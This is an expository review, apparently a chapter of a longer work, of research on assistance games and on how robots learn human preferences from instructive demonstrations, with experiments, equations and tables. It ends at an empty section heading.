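Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, reducing regret by 98 percent with three features and by 73 percent with ten. The differences were statistically significant, with an F statistic above 962 for every measure and p below 0.0001.

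One of the maps, which has two areas of high reward, shows how this happened. The expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns little except where the highest reward is. The instructive demonstrator visits both, so the robot also learns about the second area and can use that knowledge when it starts nearby.

With ten features, the robot's inferred rewards were almost as far from the true ones as after an expert demonstration, but it lost much less reward by acting on them. It evidently learned enough to choose well without learning the weights accurately. A teacher who cares about results would hope for this, although the remaining errors might matter if the robot moved to a very different map.

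The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the expert. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes a noisy demonstrator, but the simulated expert made no mistakes. The robot's inference was therefore not a best response to this expert, and some of the improvement may come from giving the robot behaviour that fit the assumption better.

One of the paper's reviewers also asked whether the result was due to showing the robot only one path, which could be part of the explanation. An expert who gave several demonstrations from different starting squares would reveal more, for instance by staying at the second-best area when the best one was too far away. The experiment did not test multiple demonstrations, so it supports instructive demonstrations mainly when the teacher can give only one.

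### How much noise should the robot assume?

In a follow-up to this experiment, the researchers varied the IRL robot's rationality parameter β (λ in the paper) and measured the robot's regret after instructive demonstrations. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of β.

The ten-step example shows why both extremes do badly. The table gives the number of steps at A that the robot would expect on average, for three possible gaps in value between A and B:

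| β that the robot assumes | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Exact optimality | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If β is 0, no demonstration can teach the robot anything. If β is very high, many different rewards lead the robot to expect the same path, so the human cannot convey that the gap is 1 rather than 3. With β = 1, the three gaps lead the robot to expect visibly different behaviour, so the human can choose a demonstration that matches the intended gap.

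The simulated teacher in this experiment did not make random mistakes. The robot still learned best when it assumed some noise, because that assumption gave the teacher more ways to express a preference. This only works with a demonstrator who knows what the robot assumes and adapts to it. A literal human would demonstrate the same path whatever β the robot used, so the best β would depend on how that human behaves.

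### Planning as a pair

An approximate best response treats the robot's method as fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also asked how to find the best pair of policies when both players adjust to each other. In general, planning for two players who know different things is extremely hard, because each must track what the other might believe. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information.

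"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" showed that a single imaginary coordinator can find the best policies for the human and the robot together. The coordinator doesn't know θ, which describes what the human wants. At each step it chooses an action for the robot and a rule for the human, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from the resulting action. So at least one best pair of policies depends only on θ, the current state and the robot's current belief about θ, not on the full history of play.

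The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of recipes. Four actions and two recipes give 4² = 16 rules, and ten recipes give over a million. Hadfield-Menell's thesis avoids listing them by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. For any plan the robot might follow, the method computes the human's best action for each θ directly and discards the other rules. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still regard exact planning as too slow for robots to do while they work, except in special kinds of game.

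### Agreeing on what an action means

The 2016 experiments used only simulated demonstrators, and a reviewer objected that the paper had no real data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users of such systems will demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn, and they advise designers to expect this. Experiments with human demonstrators are needed to find out whether people really teach this way.

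Another difficulty would remain even if people were perfectly rational. The best pair of policies is what the two players could achieve if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ. In the office example, the natural code is that two staples mean "make staples". But if the robot replied to two staples with 90 paperclips and to two paperclips with 90 staples, a human who wanted staples would do best to make two paperclips, and a robot that expected this would do best to keep its replies. The reversed code is therefore an equilibrium too. It earns 68.28 on average, which is less than the 69.27 of the natural code and even less than the 69.00 earned by the expert and the IRL robot, whose policies are not in equilibrium.

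A mismatch between the codes would be much worse. If the human values only staples and both players use the natural code, they earn 92. If the human uses the reversed code while the robot uses the natural one, they make 92 paperclips, which are worth nothing.

Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that an equilibrium can be worse than another pair of policies, using a version of Lavaland. The human is equally likely to love or hate lava, and the training map contains none. In deployment the robot has to choose between a map with lava and one without. The training map has more than one equally good route, so the human could signal which map is better by choosing a particular route. But if the human picks routes at random, the robot learns nothing from them and has to guess, and if the robot ignores the route, the human has no reason to choose it carefully. This is an equilibrium because neither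 can improve the outcome by changing policy alone. With an agreed code, the robot could learn about lava from a map that contains none, but two opposite codes would work equally well and the game gives no reason to prefer either.

In the apprenticeship game the robot cannot discover such a misunderstanding, because it gets no feedback once it acts alone. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds in which the assistant does get feedback. In each round the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and then both see the reward they earned. An assistant that misread the human's signals would see the poor rewards and could try other responses.

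Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied a human and an assistant who start without an agreed code. The human works out what a single planner in charge of both players would do, carries out the human's part, and rarely changes plans. For each human action, the assistant keeps a separate record of which responses have worked well, and it adapts when the human's plan changes. Their average reward is guaranteed to be at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero over many rounds. The researchers also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share in every such game, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

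The average shortfall may shrink slowly, because reducing its guaranteed limit to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players agree beforehand on how the human will signal a new plan through a string of actions, 100 times as many rounds are enough. The guarantee also requires the human to follow the algorithm, including the planning for both players, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a simple task.

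## How do people demonstrate when they mean to teach?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied teaching by demonstration only with simulated people, but psychologists have tested real people. People who know that a learner is watching take clearer and more roundabout paths than people who are only doing the task, and learners learn more from those paths. But few untrained people come close to the best possible teaching.

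### Choosing examples for a learner

The psychological model began with teaching concepts by example. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes a teacher who knows a concept and picks examples of it, and a learner who guesses the concept from them. Most earlier models of learning treated examples as more or less random rather than chosen on purpose.

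*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with even numbers. Someone who draws three even numbers at random, putting each one back, is as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

Suppose the numbers go up to 202, and the learner starts with equal belief in "the number 2", "even numbers" and "any whole number". There are 101 even numbers, so the examples 2, 2, 2 have a probability of 1 in 101³ if the concept is "even numbers" and 1 if it is "the number 2". After seeing them, the learner's belief in "even numbers" drops to about one in a million. If the examples are 2, 18, 202 instead, its belief in "even numbers" rises to 8/9, because "the number 2" is impossible and each of the three examples is twice as likely under "even numbers" as under "any whole number".

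Shafto and colleagues' teacher chooses with this learner in mind:

P(example | concept) is proportional to (learner's belief in the concept after the example)^α

This is a Boltzmann choice with α in place of β, where an example's value is the logarithm of the learner's belief. At α = 0, the teacher is equally likely to pick any example that fits the concept. At α = 1, the teacher picks each example with probability proportional to the belief it produces, which psychologists call probability matching. As α goes to infinity, the teacher always picks an example that produces the highest belief, which is an exact best response to that learner.

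Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. They argue that always picking the best example is fragile, because the teacher may be wrong about how the learner thinks.

The learner can allow for this teaching, as the pragmatic robot does, and the teacher can then adapt to the learner. Shafto and colleagues look for a fixed point, where another round of such reasoning changes nothing. There can be several fixed points, much as the office game had a natural code and a reversed one, so they settle on one by starting the reasoning from randomly chosen examples.

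An experiment tested the model with 73 students and a game about rectangles. Eighteen began as teachers. They saw a rectangle on a board and clicked on points to help someone else guess it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that a teacher with two points to place will put inside points in opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edge. Adjusted for area, 87 percent of the inside points were in the corners, and 97 percent of the outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

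### From examples to demonstrations

Ho and colleagues replaced the examples with whole paths through a Markov decision process. Their model has three steps:

doing: P(action | state, R) is proportional to exp(β × Q(state, action))

observing: P(R | path) is proportional to P(path | R, doing) × P(R)

showing: P(path | R) is proportional to P(R | path, observing)^α

The doer is a literal human who makes Boltzmann choices, the observer is a literal robot, and the shower is a pedagogic human. The shower chooses a path by working out what an observer who assumes the shower is only doing the task would conclude from it.

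In the park, with β = 1 for the doer, the model gives these choices:

| Walker | Chance of grass if allowed | Chance of pavement if forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doer, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Shower, α = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shower, α = 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Shower, α = 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Shower, α infinite | 1 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan's pedagogic human has an infinite α. Oddly, in the row for α = 1, a demonstrator who is showing walks on forbidden grass 23 percent of the time, about twice as often as one who is just doing the task. The formula for showing includes only the observer's belief, so the 2 points lost for walking on forbidden grass affect the choice only through what the observer infers.

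Ho and colleagues also stop after one round of reasoning, whereas Shafto and colleagues continue to a fixed point. With an exact doer and α = 1, an observer who sees a walk over the pavement puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3. Further rounds would lower this to 1/5, then 1/7, and so on towards 0. In the limit, the observer reaches the same conclusion as the pragmatic robot, even though this teacher only matches probabilities.

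### Paths to a goal

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers excluded one person because of missing data. Everyone first practised finding the reward without being told where it was. The researchers then told them its location on each of nine rounds, three for each goal. The Do group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the Show group earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

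To reach the goal marked &, a participant could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first could also lead to another goal, in the lower right corner, so going up first is clearer. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people in the Show group took the clearer way into a goal on an average of 1.82 of 3 rounds, compared with 1.05 in the Do group.

Ho and colleagues prove for a small grid that the clearer path is better evidence of the goal when the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, even if the observer sees where the path ends. In their example, a walker starts in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right, and makes a wrong move one time in ten. Someone walking to Y could end up at X by mistake, and is more likely to do so by going up first, which is a sensible step towards Y, than by going left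 first. An observer who initially considers both goals equally likely therefore assigns X a probability of 0.98 after seeing left-then-up and 0.90 after seeing up-then-left.

The difference is small and has little effect when α = 1, where a demonstrator who means to teach picks left-then-up in 52 percent of walks to X. When α = 10, they pick it in 69 percent. A partner who watches the walk as it happens has a further reason to prefer the clearer path, because they can identify the goal sooner, but the model doesn't include this.

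The model predicted no difference between the groups for the goal in the lower right corner, but people in the Show group more often swerved on the way there, changing direction more than once. They did this in an average of 0.83 of 3 rounds, compared with 0.26 in the Do group. Ho and colleagues suggest that swerving signals an intention to head straight for the goal along the diagonal. They noticed the pattern only after looking at the paths, so it is weaker evidence than the result they predicted.

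### Safe and dangerous tiles

When a person reaches a goal, they show what the goal is, but not how they value the tiles along the way. The second experiment therefore used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color could be safe or lose the person 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the goal always earned 10 points. Sixty new people took part, and the researchers analysed the data from 58, with 29 in each group.

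On each round, everyone learned which colours were safe. People in the Show group also knew that another person would learn from watching them and then use that knowledge on a different grid. The change of grid matters because on the same grid the learner could copy the best path.

People in the Do group took efficient routes. Those in the Show group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between colours:

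| Average per round | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Spread of visits over the three colours (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first coloured tile | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The two groups' total points did not differ detectably. Extra steps carried no penalty in this game, so people could teach without giving up reward. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much reward people would give up to teach, the central choice in the paperclip example.

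Ho and colleagues fitted both models to both groups. The model of doing described the Do group better, and the model of showing described the Show group better, even though the randomness of the model of doing was adjusted to fit the data. For the Do group, the best-fitting β in the model of doing was 50 for seven of the eight reward functions and 25 for the other. For the Show group, it was between 3 and 13 for half of the reward functions. A machine that assumes everyone is a noisy doer could therefore easily mistake careful teaching for carelessness.

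The best-fitting α for the Show group was 1 for five of the reward functions, and 5, 10 and 20 for the others. These are rough group-level estimates, but they give little reason to treat human teachers as exact best responders.

The researchers also gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which looks for the reward weights that make the observed behaviour most likely. Although the algorithm assumes a literal human, it estimated the true weights more accurately from showing than from doing. This held for paths from both people and the models. Someone just doing the task who crosses one orange tile might have made a mistake or taken a shortcut, but someone who returns to orange several times evidently doesn't lose points there.

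The researchers probably helped the algorithm by not letting it give coloured or white tiles a positive weight. Without that limit, it could have inferred from the loops that people enjoyed stepping on orange tiles. Milli and Dragan later reused these demonstrations to compare literal and pragmatic robots.

### Teaching while doing the task

The 2016 model leaves out the demonstrator's own rewards, which is why its shower sometimes walks on forbidden grass. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, put them back. Their demonstrator plans ahead to collect two kinds of reward at each step:

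task reward + κ × (observer's belief in the true reward function after the step − belief before it)

κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching, and κ = 0 gives an ordinary doer. In the park with β = 1, an observer's belief that grass is forbidden rises by 0.14 after a walk over the pavement and falls by 0.31 after one over the grass. If grass really is forbidden, the pavement is therefore better by 2 + 0.45κ points, and caring about teaching can only strengthen the case for it.

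In the new model, the state includes the observer's belief. This explains looping, because stepping back onto an orange tile can be worthwhile while the observer is unsure about orange but pointless once the observer is sure. The new model described the Show group significantly better than a version in which the observer learns nothing from actions for seven of the eight reward functions, but described the Do group significantly better for only one.

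Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, extended the work from showing what is rewarded to showing how things work. They gave 80 people a grid with green tiles that could throw a player over the next square. "Strong" green tiles did this three times in four and "weak" ones one time in four. Players lost 10 points for landing on a red tile and 1 for each step, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The 41 people in the Show group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell if the green tiles were strong or weak.

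Jumping over a red tile loses 5 points less on average from a strong tile than from a weak one, 2.5 points compared with 7.5. If walking round loses 5 points, a sensible player jumps from a strong tile and walks round from a weak one. An observer who understands this learns about the tile's strength from the attempt, even if the jump fails. But an observer who only counts how often jumps succeed learns no more from a risky jump than from a safe one, so a teacher demonstrating for that observer has no reason to take the risk.

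People in the Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those in the Do group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. In the researchers' simulations, only teachers who expected the observer to reason about intentions took more risky jumps. This is the best evidence in these studies that people who teach rely on the learner to see a purpose in their actions. People in the Show group were also willing to risk their own points, but they had a good reason to, because 50 points depended on their partner's answer.

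### Do observers use the fact that they are being taught?

A pragmatic learner should draw stronger conclusions from a demonstration that is meant to teach. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants, each of whom watched one and judged which colours were safe. Half were told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours, regardless of whether the demonstrator had actually been trying to teach.

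Demonstrations from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, while telling observers that their partner was teaching multiplied them by only 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 75 percent of the time would be right 82 percent of the time in the first case and 77 percent in the second.

Observers' beliefs had more effect on their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, observers were 3.3 points more confident after a real teaching demonstration, and 3.6 points more confident if they had read that their partner was teaching. Ho and colleagues found no sign that the instructions helped more when they were true. These results only partly support the theory, because a purely pragmatic learner should do better when it knows that its partner is teaching and worse when it wrongly believes this.

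In the experiment with green tiles, 320 observers judged whether the tiles were strong or weak. Demonstrations by the Show group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers about the teaching made no detectable difference. Ho and colleagues think this may be because there were only two possible answers and the teaching demonstrations were already much clearer.

Children sometimes respond differently to a demonstration when the adult seems to be teaching them. Ho and colleagues reanalysed a study by Király, Csibra and Gergely in which infants watched an adult who switched on a light with their head. The adult's hands were either free or holding a blanket. When the adult had first looked at the infant and called the infant by name, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free. The researchers found no such difference when the adult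 had not addressed the infant. An adult who deliberately shows an infant this method with their hands free presumably thinks that using the head matters.

In another of the reanalysed studies, by Butler and Markman, an experimenter put a magnetic block on some paperclips while tidying up. Four-year-olds explored similar blocks more if the experimenter had said "Look, watch this" than if the experimenter had put the block there deliberately without addressing them. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. The model reproduces both results, but Ho and colleagues built these versions of it after the findings were known, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would have been.

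### How good are untrained teachers?

Ho and colleagues compare teaching with doing the task. People look much less skilled when their teaching is compared with the best possible teaching. Cakmak and Thomaz had already found that people without instructions taught a robot a concept inefficiently in several ways (*Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*). Cakmak and Lopes (2012) then tested demonstrations for an IRL learner in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*.

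The 80 participants had to teach a robot to cross a map. They chose only where each demonstration started, and the computer filled in the best route from there. The learner assumed that every step was exactly optimal, so each step ruled out every set of reward weights under which another step would have been better. The researchers measured uncertainty as the share of possible weights that remained.

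A good starting point for a demonstration is one where two routes are almost equally good. If the demonstrator takes the shorter route across rough ground, the robot can infer that the penalty for crossing it is not very large. A demonstration that starts right beside the goal reveals almost nothing. Cakmak and Lopes wrote an algorithm that looks for informative starting points one at a time. With randomly chosen demonstrations, learners needed 8 to 16 times as many examples, on average, to reach similar performance.

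Half of the participants received only the task and a request to choose informative paths. The other half also read a short explanation advising them to show every type of terrain and start where the alternatives were also good. Each row of the table covers ten people without the advice and ten with it.

| What the robot had to learn | Best possible choice, no advice | Best possible choice, advice | Uncertainty, no advice | Uncertainty, advice | Uncertainty, algorithm |
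|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two targets are equally valuable | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One target is worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Only 5 of the 40 people without advice taught as well as possible, compared with 17 of the 40 with advice. The drop in uncertainty was statistically significant only for the penalized dark terrain. Some people assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, and others started very close to the goal or gave too few demonstrations.

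These results are compatible with those of Ho and colleagues, whose participants could loop and take detours but could not choose where to start. Stepping on every safe colour is a fairly obvious way to teach. It is harder to find the one place on a map where a small change in the reward would change the best route, and doing so requires some idea of how the learner reasons.

People differ in whether they think about the learner when they teach. Vélez, Chen and colleagues, in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples for learners, and a model of the learners' beliefs described the participants' choices best. But *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025) reports three experiments in which some participants reasoned about what the learner knew and others used a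 simpler rule.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching task in which a learner moves down a network of points with different rewards but knows only some of the links between them. The teacher sees the whole network and one path the learner took, and can reveal a single link. A good teacher works out which useful link the learner seems not to know. A simpler method is to reveal a link between two high rewards, whether or not the learner already knows it.

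People's scores formed two clusters, a higher one that fits reasoning about the learner and a lower one that fits the lazy method. People who practised on networks where the lazy method worked relied on it more and did worse on later networks where it failed. Asking people during practice to mark three links the learner might not know improved their teaching, even after the researchers stopped asking. The same exercise did not reliably improve the language models that Harootonian and colleagues tested. Most of these already taught much like the model that reasons about the learner.

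This task involves advice rather than demonstration, so the proportions may not apply to robots. But if demonstrators differ in the same way, a robot that uses a single α for everyone will infer too much from some people's actions and too little from others'.

What a teacher can convey also depends on whether they use language or demonstrations. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found in a teaching game that language-based teaching worsened more than demonstration when teacher and learner perceived things differently, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

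Training can narrow the gap between ordinary and good teachers. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) used an algorithm that chooses good lessons to guide novices who were teaching a robot a movement skill with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89 percent on the skill people had practised teaching and by 70 percent on skills new to them.

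## What does a machine gain by reading actions as deliberate signals?

A robot that expects a person to teach it can learn from what the person chose not to do. If someone preparing a meal doesn't use the spinach that a salad would need, the meal is probably not a salad. In simulated cooking games, pairs that use such signals have finished the right recipe about twice as often as pairs in which the human acts as if working alone and the robot expects this. There is much less evidence from real people. One of the most capable assistants so far helps people build houses in Minecraft without assuming that they are trying to teach it.

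### An equilibrium between teacher and learner

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combines Shafto and colleagues' account of teaching with the assistance game. Shafto's teacher wants the learner to believe the truth, whereas the human in this model wants a meal cooked and teaches the robot only because it is more useful when better informed.

In each turn the robot moves first and the human sees its move before choosing. Three rules define the solution:

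human's choice: P(a_H | θ) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

robot's new belief in θ: proportional to P(a_H | θ) × b(θ)

robot's choice: the a_R with the highest expected Q, given its belief b

Q is the total reward the pair can expect from this point if the human's goal is θ. It depends on what the robot will believe later, because a misinformed robot will do the wrong thing. Those beliefs depend on how the robot expects the human to choose, and the human's choice depends on Q. A set of policies and beliefs that are consistent with one another is called a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*. Fisac and colleagues compute it backwards from the last turn. They assume the human can work out the robot's belief, and treat any errors in doing so as part of the noise in the human's choices. As in the office game, there can be several equilibria, and the researchers expect people to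 settle on the most natural one.

In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The salad also needs spinach, while the soup requires the robot to purée the tomatoes. In the second turn, the human waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to switch to soup. A pragmatic robot infers that a person who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it makes soup. The human acts the same way with both robots, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from how each robot interprets those actions.

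They also calculated how often each pair would succeed with four recipes that the robot at first considered equally likely:

| Simulated human | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Exact | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the human's choices are so noisy that neither pair does much better than picking one of the four recipes at random. At β = 2.5 and above, the pragmatic pair does about as well as a literal pair with a human who never makes mistakes. Both the human and the robot differ between the columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the robot.

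### Planning with an imperfect human

Finding such an equilibrium takes a lot of computing. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made it much faster with the shortcut that Hadfield-Menell also describes in his thesis, which avoids listing every rule the human could follow. Their version also allows for a human who makes mistakes:

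Q_H(s, a_H) = expected value of the robot's plan after it sees a_H

value of the plan in s = R(s) + γ × (sum over a_H of P(a_H | Q_H) × Q_H(s, a_H))

Here s includes the human's goal, and P can be any rule for choosing actions that depends only on their Q-values. If the human always picks the best action, the sum is the highest Q-value. If the human is a Boltzmann chooser, it is an average of the Q-values that gives more weight to better actions. The planner can therefore allow for both signalling and mistakes.

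With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. Larger games still needed approximate methods. With four recipes and four ingredients, the best of these produced the right meal about 63 percent of the time within a fixed number of samples.

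Some of the signals the planning produced are surprising. In the sandwich-or-soup game, a human who wants soup still starts with tomatoes, but one who wants a sandwich does nothing, which would be a poor first move for someone cooking alone. Bread and meat go into both recipes, so preparing either could mislead the robot. The sandwich needs only three portions, so two cooks can skip one turn between them and still finish in two rounds. In games with three ingredients, pairs that used such signals always prepared the right recipe, while literal pairs failed up to half the time.

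Malik and colleagues then varied how the simulated human actually behaved. When the human signalled, the human and robot succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, even if the human chose noisily. When the human acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if the human chose without noise and about 40 percent if the human chose noisily. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether the human signals, which the robot's designer doesn't control.

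They also ran a small pilot study with people. It gave some signs that people signal to a robot and that a robot trained for this can use those signals, but they describe the evidence as very preliminary.

### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac looked for games in which a robot can get the same benefit from a short chain of reasoning instead of full planning. The chain has four players, and each after the first responds to the one before:

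- H0 is a literal human, who makes Boltzmann choices and ignores the robot.
- R1 is a literal robot. It interprets the human as H0 and makes a Boltzmann choice of its own.
- H2 is a pedagogic human, who chooses with R1's response in mind.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which interprets the human as H2 and picks the best response.

Only R3 acts in the real world. The other three are part of its reasoning.

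The example is a building game that starts with two blocks, one on top of the other. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds one. The human wants one of two shapes, here called wide and tall. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each wrong block loses 1.

| Human's block | Robot's block | Points if the goal is wide | Points if the goal is tall |
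|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose H0 never makes mistakes. With the wide goal H0 always builds at the side, and with the tall goal H0 is equally likely to build at the side or on top. This is the park again, with the side in place of the pavement. If b is the prior belief in the wide goal, R1's belief after seeing a block at the side is

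2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is 1/3. R1 expects 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 points from building at the side and 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 from building on top, so its best response is to build on top, which completes the tall shape. If the human builds on top instead, R1 is certain that the goal is tall and completes the tall shape by building at the side. A person who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it from a robot that always picks its best response.

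The same thing happens whenever b is below 1/3, because the belief then can't reach 1/2, however skilful R1 assumes the human to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in this case, meaning nothing the person does in that turn can correct it.

### Noise in the imagined robot

If R1 always picks its best response, H2 has no clearer action to choose. R1 completes the tall shape whatever H2 does, so H2 earns 0 points if the goal is wide and 2 points if it is tall. H2 therefore has no reason to prefer one action over another under either goal. If H2 breaks ties evenly, R3 learns nothing from the choice, and its belief in the wide goal stays at 0.2. R3 does worse than R1, whose belief rose to 1/3.

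Now suppose that R1 is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1. After a block at the side, its better option leads by 0.67 points, so it picks the worse one, the side, with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.67)) = 0.34

After a block on top, its better option leads by 2 points, and it makes the mistake of building on top with probability

1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.12

H2 can now compare the two actions:

| Goal | Value of building at the side | Value of building on top |
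|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 |
| Tall | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

Each goal now has its own best action. A block at the side leaves R1 less sure of the goal, so R1 makes more mistakes. Those mistakes help a human who wants the wide shape, so that human builds at the side. A human who wants the tall shape avoids them by building on top. If H2 always takes the better action, R3 can be certain that a block at the side means "wide".

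The signal exists only because of noise in R1, a robot that R3 imagines and nobody ever meets. The amount of noise matters too:

| β of the imagined robot R1 | Advantage of the side if the goal is wide | Advantage of the top if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 |

A human who wants the tall shape has little reason to prefer one block over another when R1 is almost random, and neither human has much reason to when R1 is almost exact. An exact H2 would act on even the smallest advantage, but real people would not. If R1 has a β of 10, a human would need a β well over 1,000 to signal reliably.

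With β = 1 for R1 and the values above, R3's belief in the wide goal after a block at the side would be 0.31 if H2's β were 1, 0.71 if it were 5, and 0.95 if it were 10. So if R3 assumes a rather careless teacher, it learns no more from the block than a literal robot that assumes a perfect human.

Someone placing a block probably wouldn't work through R1's error rates. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest the signal could instead be a focal point, a convention that people settle on because it seems natural. Someone who wanted the wide shape and ignored the robot would build at the side anyway.

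The pragmatic robot infers which shape the person wants, but its last move in this game is the same either way. It adds a block at the side, which completes the wide shape if the person built at the side and the tall shape if they built on top. The example shows how a pragmatic robot can give a person back control over the result, but a robot that always built at the side, without inferring anything from the person's move, would do so just as well.

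### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 are an optimal pair if both choose without error and two conditions hold. First, no action is best for H2 under more than one goal. Second, after the signal, the pair can still earn as much as it could have if the robot had known the goal from the start.

No pair can do better than one in which the robot already knows the goal. When the conditions hold, R3 learns the goal from a single action and the human gives up nothing to convey it, so the pair does just as well. Neither player can then gain by changing policy, so there is no need to consider further levels such as H4 and R5.

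The block game meets both conditions, but many games won't. In the paperclip game, for example, the human had to give up some reward to signal a weak preference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac provide an algorithm that checks the conditions and lists the signals for each goal. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions. If one action is the best signal for two goals, the algorithm reports that the game is outside its scope. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such cases for later work.

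They tested the method on the block game in simulation, without human participants, using a range of priors and values of β. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate, but testing that claim would require people who are not trying to signal.

### Learning from human teachers

The best evidence that real teaching can help a machine that expects it comes from lessons made up of separate examples. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), built a learner that assumes its teacher makes a Boltzmann choice from a batch of examples, favouring those that would help the learner most. It adjusts its estimate of the reward weights after each example:

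new estimate = old estimate − η × g(chosen) − 2βη² × (g(chosen) − average g in the batch)

Here g is the direction of weight change that would make the learner fit an example worse, and η is the step size. Examples count for more in the average if the learner thinks the teacher was likely to choose them. With β = 0 the last term disappears, leaving a naive learner that only fits the example it receives. The teacher-aware learner also moves towards weights that explain why the teacher preferred this example to the others.

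Yuan and colleagues asked people to teach both learners the rewards on a 5-by-5 map of good, bad and neutral squares. In each turn, the computer drew arrows on ten random squares, each showing which way to go from that square. The participant picked the arrow that seemed most helpful given what the learner currently believed. On all five maps, the teacher-aware learner ended up closer to the true rewards and earned more than the naive one, and the differences were highly significant. Simulated teachers got better results than people did.

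When a computer picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner did not benefit, because it treated the random choices as informative. The result with people therefore depends on people choosing helpfully, and they evidently did so well enough for a crude model of teaching to work.

Part of the advantage may come from taking larger steps. In the tests with simulated teachers, η was 0.001 and β was around 10,000, so the multiplier on the last term was about 20 times the one on the ordinary step. A naive learner with a larger η might have closed some of the gap. The participants also had an easier task than most people who work with a robot, because they chose from only ten options and knew what the learner believed.

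### An assistant that does not expect teaching

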